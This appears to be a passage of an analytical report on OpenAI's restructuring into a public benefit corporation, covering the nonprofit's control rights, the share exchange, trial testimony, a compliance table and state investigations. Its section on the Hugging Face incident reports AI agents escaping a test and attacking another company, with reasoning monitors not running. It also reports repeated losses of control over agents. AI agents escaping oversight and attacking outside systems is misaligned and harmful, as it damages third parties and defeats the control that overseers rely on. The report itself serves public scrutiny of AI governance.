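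The Safety and Security Committee can still keep a dangerous AGI system off the market, but the nonprofit can no longer reserve a safe one for the public simply because it thinks investors should not own it. The coalition called this "a poignant loss", though it accepted that the old right would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing. If Microsoft's 2023 contract defined AGI by profits, as reported, the nonprofit may have had less to lose than the coalition assumed.

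The stop-and-assist commitment survived in a weaker form. California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter, and describes it as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that this was "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition agreed it was important, but noted that the commitment would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate. The old operating agreement had ranked the Charter above profit. Now, if a rival came close to AGI first, the PBC's directors would have to ignore shareholders' interests only if they treated the choice to stop competing as a safety decision. They might well do so, because the commitment was meant to prevent an unsafe race, but the certificate does not require them to.

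### Exchanging the caps for shares

The nonprofit received ordinary shares in place of its right to all profits above the caps. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the PBC's valuation of $500 billion. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price.

In a simple model, whether the old terms would have been better for the nonprofit depends on the total value, V, that OpenAI eventually produces for its owners. Let C be the most that all investors and employees together could have received under their caps. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received whatever was left, V − C. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V = C/0.74, or about 1.35C. Above that point, the nonprofit would have received more under the old terms.

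This illustration leaves out the warrant, the dilution of the nonprofit's stake when the PBC issues new shares, and the small stake the nonprofit already had, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2%. OpenAI has not disclosed C either. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated it at about $272 billion, which would put the crossing point at roughly $368 billion.

| Eventual value (V) | Old terms, if C is $272 billion | New terms (26%) |
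|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $1,300 billion |

Levine's figure is probably too low, because OpenAI raised more money afterwards and Microsoft's largest cap had started its annual increases. If C were twice as high, the crossing point would be about $735 billion. V is the value OpenAI eventually produces, not its price on the day of the exchange, so the second row does not mean the nonprofit lost $98 billion in October 2025. Its old claim would have been worth nothing if OpenAI had never outgrown the caps. The exchange leaves the nonprofit with more if OpenAI does moderately well and much less if it does extraordinarily well, which was the case the caps were meant for.

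The warrant would return some of that loss, but only if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold, which would value the company at about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. The Information reported that at that valuation the nonprofit might receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In the table, the gap at $5 trillion is about $3.4 trillion.

The coalition feared that a 15-year deadline would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution. OpenAI describes the price as being measured when the warrant expires, "after 15 years". On that reading, the nonprofit would gain nothing from reaching the target early, though it would still have a large financial interest in growth.

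### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

In his 5 May letter to employees, Altman argued for ordinary shares on the grounds that capped profits made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does make any one company less likely to outgrow its caps, but it also means that keeping the caps would have cost investors less. Obsolete asked why anyone would fight to remove the caps unless investors thought OpenAI might reach them.

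In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he saw no reason to lift the caps on money OpenAI had already received. One possible reason is that Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring. It supported the deal, which gave it shares worth about $135 billion. This helps explain why OpenAI agreed to the exchange, but it is weaker evidence that the exchange was fair to the nonprofit.

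Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, possibly more than $500 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, described the exchange as "humanity voluntarily surrendering tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". These estimates depend on how likely one thinks an extraordinary success is. Altman had compared OpenAI with the clothing company Patagonia, another public benefit corporation. Mowshowitz replied that a nonprofit holds 98% of Patagonia's shares.

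The attorneys general accepted the deal's financial terms. Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her aims but gives no valuation. California's memorandum relies on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot check either judgment without knowing the caps and the details of the warrant.

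*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) emphasised what the nonprofit could now do with its shares. The nonprofit pledged $25 billion for work on health and on technical ways to reduce the risks of AI. The December 2024 plan had not mentioned AI safety among the nonprofit's future causes, so the pledge brought its grants closer to the mission, though OpenAI gave no timetable for spending the money.

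### Better than what?

The coalition called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Its November statement judged the December plan a little more harshly than its April letter had, changing the answer on the stop-and-assist commitment from "Unknown" to "No by default" and the one on AGI from "No by default" to "No". This makes the improvement look slightly larger. The main gains do not depend on those changes, because the December plan would have left the nonprofit without the power to appoint directors or stop a release.

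In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded a week after the restructuring, Whitmer said the deal was certainly better than the December plan. He found it harder to call it great compared with the old structure, and considered it "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

Mowshowitz was angry about the money but thought the terms on control were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a public benefit corporation. He wrote that the nonprofit's control would matter more than the lost profits if the nonprofit kept it and used it well. Weissman of Public Citizen called the control "illusory" because he had seen no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business.

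## How the remaining safeguards have worked since November 2025

Weissman had seen no evidence of the nonprofit restraining the business, but some emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

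Kolter was describing his own committee, but he was under oath and gave a number, so his testimony is the best evidence so far that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quoted the testimony in a September report, pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. The committee already existed in September 2024, so the delays may have come before the restructuring. The company may have offered no resistance because it respects the committee, or because the committee never asked for a delay that would have done the company much harm.

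### Oversight without a known staff

All of the committee's members are part-time directors, so it needs staff to find out what is happening inside the company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Not For Private Gain found hires for grant-making and general operations, but no public evidence of anyone whose job was to help oversee the PBC. The nonprofit also had no chief executive as of September. Under the October 2025 agreements, the PBC must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost. The committee may be borrowing PBC employees, in which case it would depend on the people it supervises for information.

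At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition read this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the nonprofit's duty to supervise. The question was about research rather than supervision, which weakens the evidence for that reading. But OpenAI described the nonprofit similarly in a March 2026 update. It listed the nonprofit's purposes as helping people use AI to solve hard problems and preparing for the new problems that advanced AI creates, and did not include supervising the PBC.

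Even the grant-making started slowly. In March the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At that minimum rate, it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it pledged.

### What the Musk trial decided

The trial produced useful testimony but no ruling on the restructuring. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint that OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The court was also not examining how well the safeguards worked. The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

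PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. He would have to overturn the finding on timing before a court could consider the rest of his case. Other critics took the evidence to Bonta. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a 6 May letter in which more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged him to revisit the 2025 deal.

### The Hugging Face incident

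In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI employees had earlier chances to stop the test. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Not For Private Gain concluded that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and questioned whether the PBC was obeying the rule that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions.

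That rule limits what the PBC's directors may consider, but employees made the known decisions. If no director took part, perhaps nobody broke the rule, but then it also did nothing to prevent the attack. If directors did take part, a bad decision would not prove that they had put shareholders first, since they might have underestimated the agents. An investigator would need to know the directors' reasons to establish a breach. The public evidence is stronger for carelessness than for a forbidden motive.

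The committee's authority is broader than the directors' rule because it covers safety practices in both the development and release of models, including internal tests. But the delays Kolter described came at or before a final review for release, whereas these agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing the models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. As of September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes or had any say in the decision to resume testing.

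Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, although the coalition judged OpenAI's incident the most serious. Whatever the committee did, it did not prevent this kind of failure at OpenAI.

OpenAI did later accept some commercial cost for the sake of safety. In August it paused a significant number of training and testing workloads for its next model, Astra, until they met stricter security requirements. It had preliminarily found that Astra might have a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. That is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release.

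The pause also exposed the framework's lack of safeguards for models at the critical level, which OpenAI had intended to write before any model got there. OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year, and the text did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

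### The September 2026 compliance table

Not For Private Gain also assessed 20 commitments from the 2025 agreements one by one. The verdicts below are the coalition's own words.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N stock, publication of the Charter, the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The nonprofit directors' duty to the mission, the committee's contractual approval right, meetings with the attorneys general |
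| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions, resources for the nonprofit, an independent majority on the PBC's board |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, the first annual mission report |

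"Presumed compliant" mostly means the coalition had found no sign of a breach. For example, it could not confirm that the committee's approval right was still in place, because OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract.

Of the three "potentially noncompliant" entries, the one on resources has a firmer basis than the one on safety decisions, which depends on motives that nobody outside the company knows. The nonprofit has not announced any oversight staff, which it could easily have done if it had hired some, though it had no obligation to do so.

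The entry on independence depends on what counts as a tie to the company. In September, only Altman among the PBC's nine directors was an employee or manager, so eight were independent by that narrow test. But the coalition listed commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the nine, including Altman. If all those ties counted, only three directors would be independent, two short of a majority. The agreements let the PBC's board decide which directors are independent, so OpenAI can probably defend its answer even if outsiders find it unconvincing.

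A director's personal stake in an OpenAI supplier is a clearer conflict of interest than running a company that buys from OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers, and a customer does not necessarily gain when OpenAI's share price rises. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026, *Musk v. Altman* revealed that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreements.

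OpenAI has since met one of the two commitments marked "to be determined". On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the nonprofit's board. The other commitment was to publish an annual report on progress towards the mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it when the coalition wrote in September. The coalition wanted the report to cover what counts as a "safety and security" decision, how often the committee had intervened, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

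### Two boards with nine directors in common

Christiano's appointment brought the nonprofit's board to 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It dismissed the appointment as last-minute, which is a little harsh, since OpenAI made it more than six weeks before the deadline.

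The overlap matters most if the nonprofit wants to dismiss a PBC director. If the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority, a dismissal needs six votes, so Christiano and Kolter would have to persuade four people who also serve on the PBC's board. The director they wanted to remove might also have a vote. Christiano and Kolter can still question the company's decisions without owing any duty to its shareholders. An AI safety researcher may be especially useful in that role if the company gives him the information he needs.

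### Control after a share offering

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not in itself end the nonprofit's control, which comes from its Class N stock rather than its share of the profits. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the PBC's board. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to create other stock with the right to vote for directors, or to change its certificate in ways that harm the Class N holder.

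The nonprofit's stake still offers some protection, because other shareholders need two thirds of all shares to remove a director. If each share has one vote and the nonprofit holds a fraction s of the shares, removing a director over its opposition requires the support of (2/3) ÷ (1 − s) of the remaining shares.

| Nonprofit's stake | Support needed among all other shares |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
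| 22.3% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

The second row is the coalition's estimate of the stake after a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, assuming OpenAI issued new shares for the whole amount. Selling shares to the public would reduce the stake further. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, without saying whether its own contribution would come from the nonprofit's shares. A smaller stake would make the nonprofit's appointees less secure, though investors still could not pick their replacements.

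A greater danger is that the nonprofit might agree to weaken its own rights to make the shares easier to sell. Most of the directors who would give that consent would also be selling the shares. Not For Private Gain therefore asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive the offering.

### What the mission asks of OpenAI

Critics also accuse OpenAI of weakening its mission. Its tax filings for 2022 and 2023 described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, says only that OpenAI will ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, believes it shows that OpenAI puts profits ahead of safety. He also believes it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for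 safety when the mission does not mention it (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it said its wording and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

The change matters less legally than critics suggest, because the directors' duty comes from the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which already omitted "safely", and the PBC's certificate now has an explicit rule on safety decisions. Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger for decisions outside that rule, where critics could have cited a mission that mentioned safety.

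The *OpenAI Report Card* also relies on the claim that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since it dropped the word. But in its more detailed account, those closures span roughly two years, so some came before the restructuring. The closure of the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack is more relevant to how the new structure has worked.

The Charter, including its stop-and-assist commitment, remains on OpenAI's website. But Not For Private Gain said OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it regarded the commitment, and asked for a description of any preparations to carry it out. The coalition also noticed that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI. Under that description, helping a rival finish first would be a failure, even if it served OpenAI's actual mission.

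The question may soon become practical, because Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Under the April 2026 terms, a declaration of AGI would matter less to Microsoft than it would have before.

### The states investigate

Both attorneys general have used their powers to investigate OpenAI. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state's justice department had served the company with an investigative subpoena. A subpoena demands information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Delaware could use what it learns to enforce the 2025 conditions or the nonprofit directors' duty, or to bring an ordinary consumer case.

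California Attorney General Bonta went further on 16 November and sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about how carefully it tested them. He blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he can prove that the PBC's directors shared those priorities when they made safety decisions, that evidence could help show a breach of the mission-only rule.

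The caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, either of which Bonta could have used to sue a company with no nonprofit parent. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, it may allow an argument that OpenAI broke other laws, including charity law. But Bonta's introduction focuses on dangerous testing, misleading assurances and OpenAI's failure to follow its own policies. In it, he refers to the nonprofit and the PBC together as "OpenAI" and does not separately accuse the nonprofit of failing to supervise the business.

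This approach may be easier than a charity case, in which the state would have to overcome courts' reluctance to second-guess directors. It could change how OpenAI tests its models, because Bonta wants court orders to stop the practices he considers unlawful. He is also seeking any profits from those practices and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Any penalty the nonprofit paid would come out of money it holds for the public.

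The suit also casts doubt on how much the attorneys general learn from the regular meetings that the 2025 agreements require. Xinhua reported that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. He evidently did not think OpenAI's leaders had told his office enough in those meetings.

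OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.
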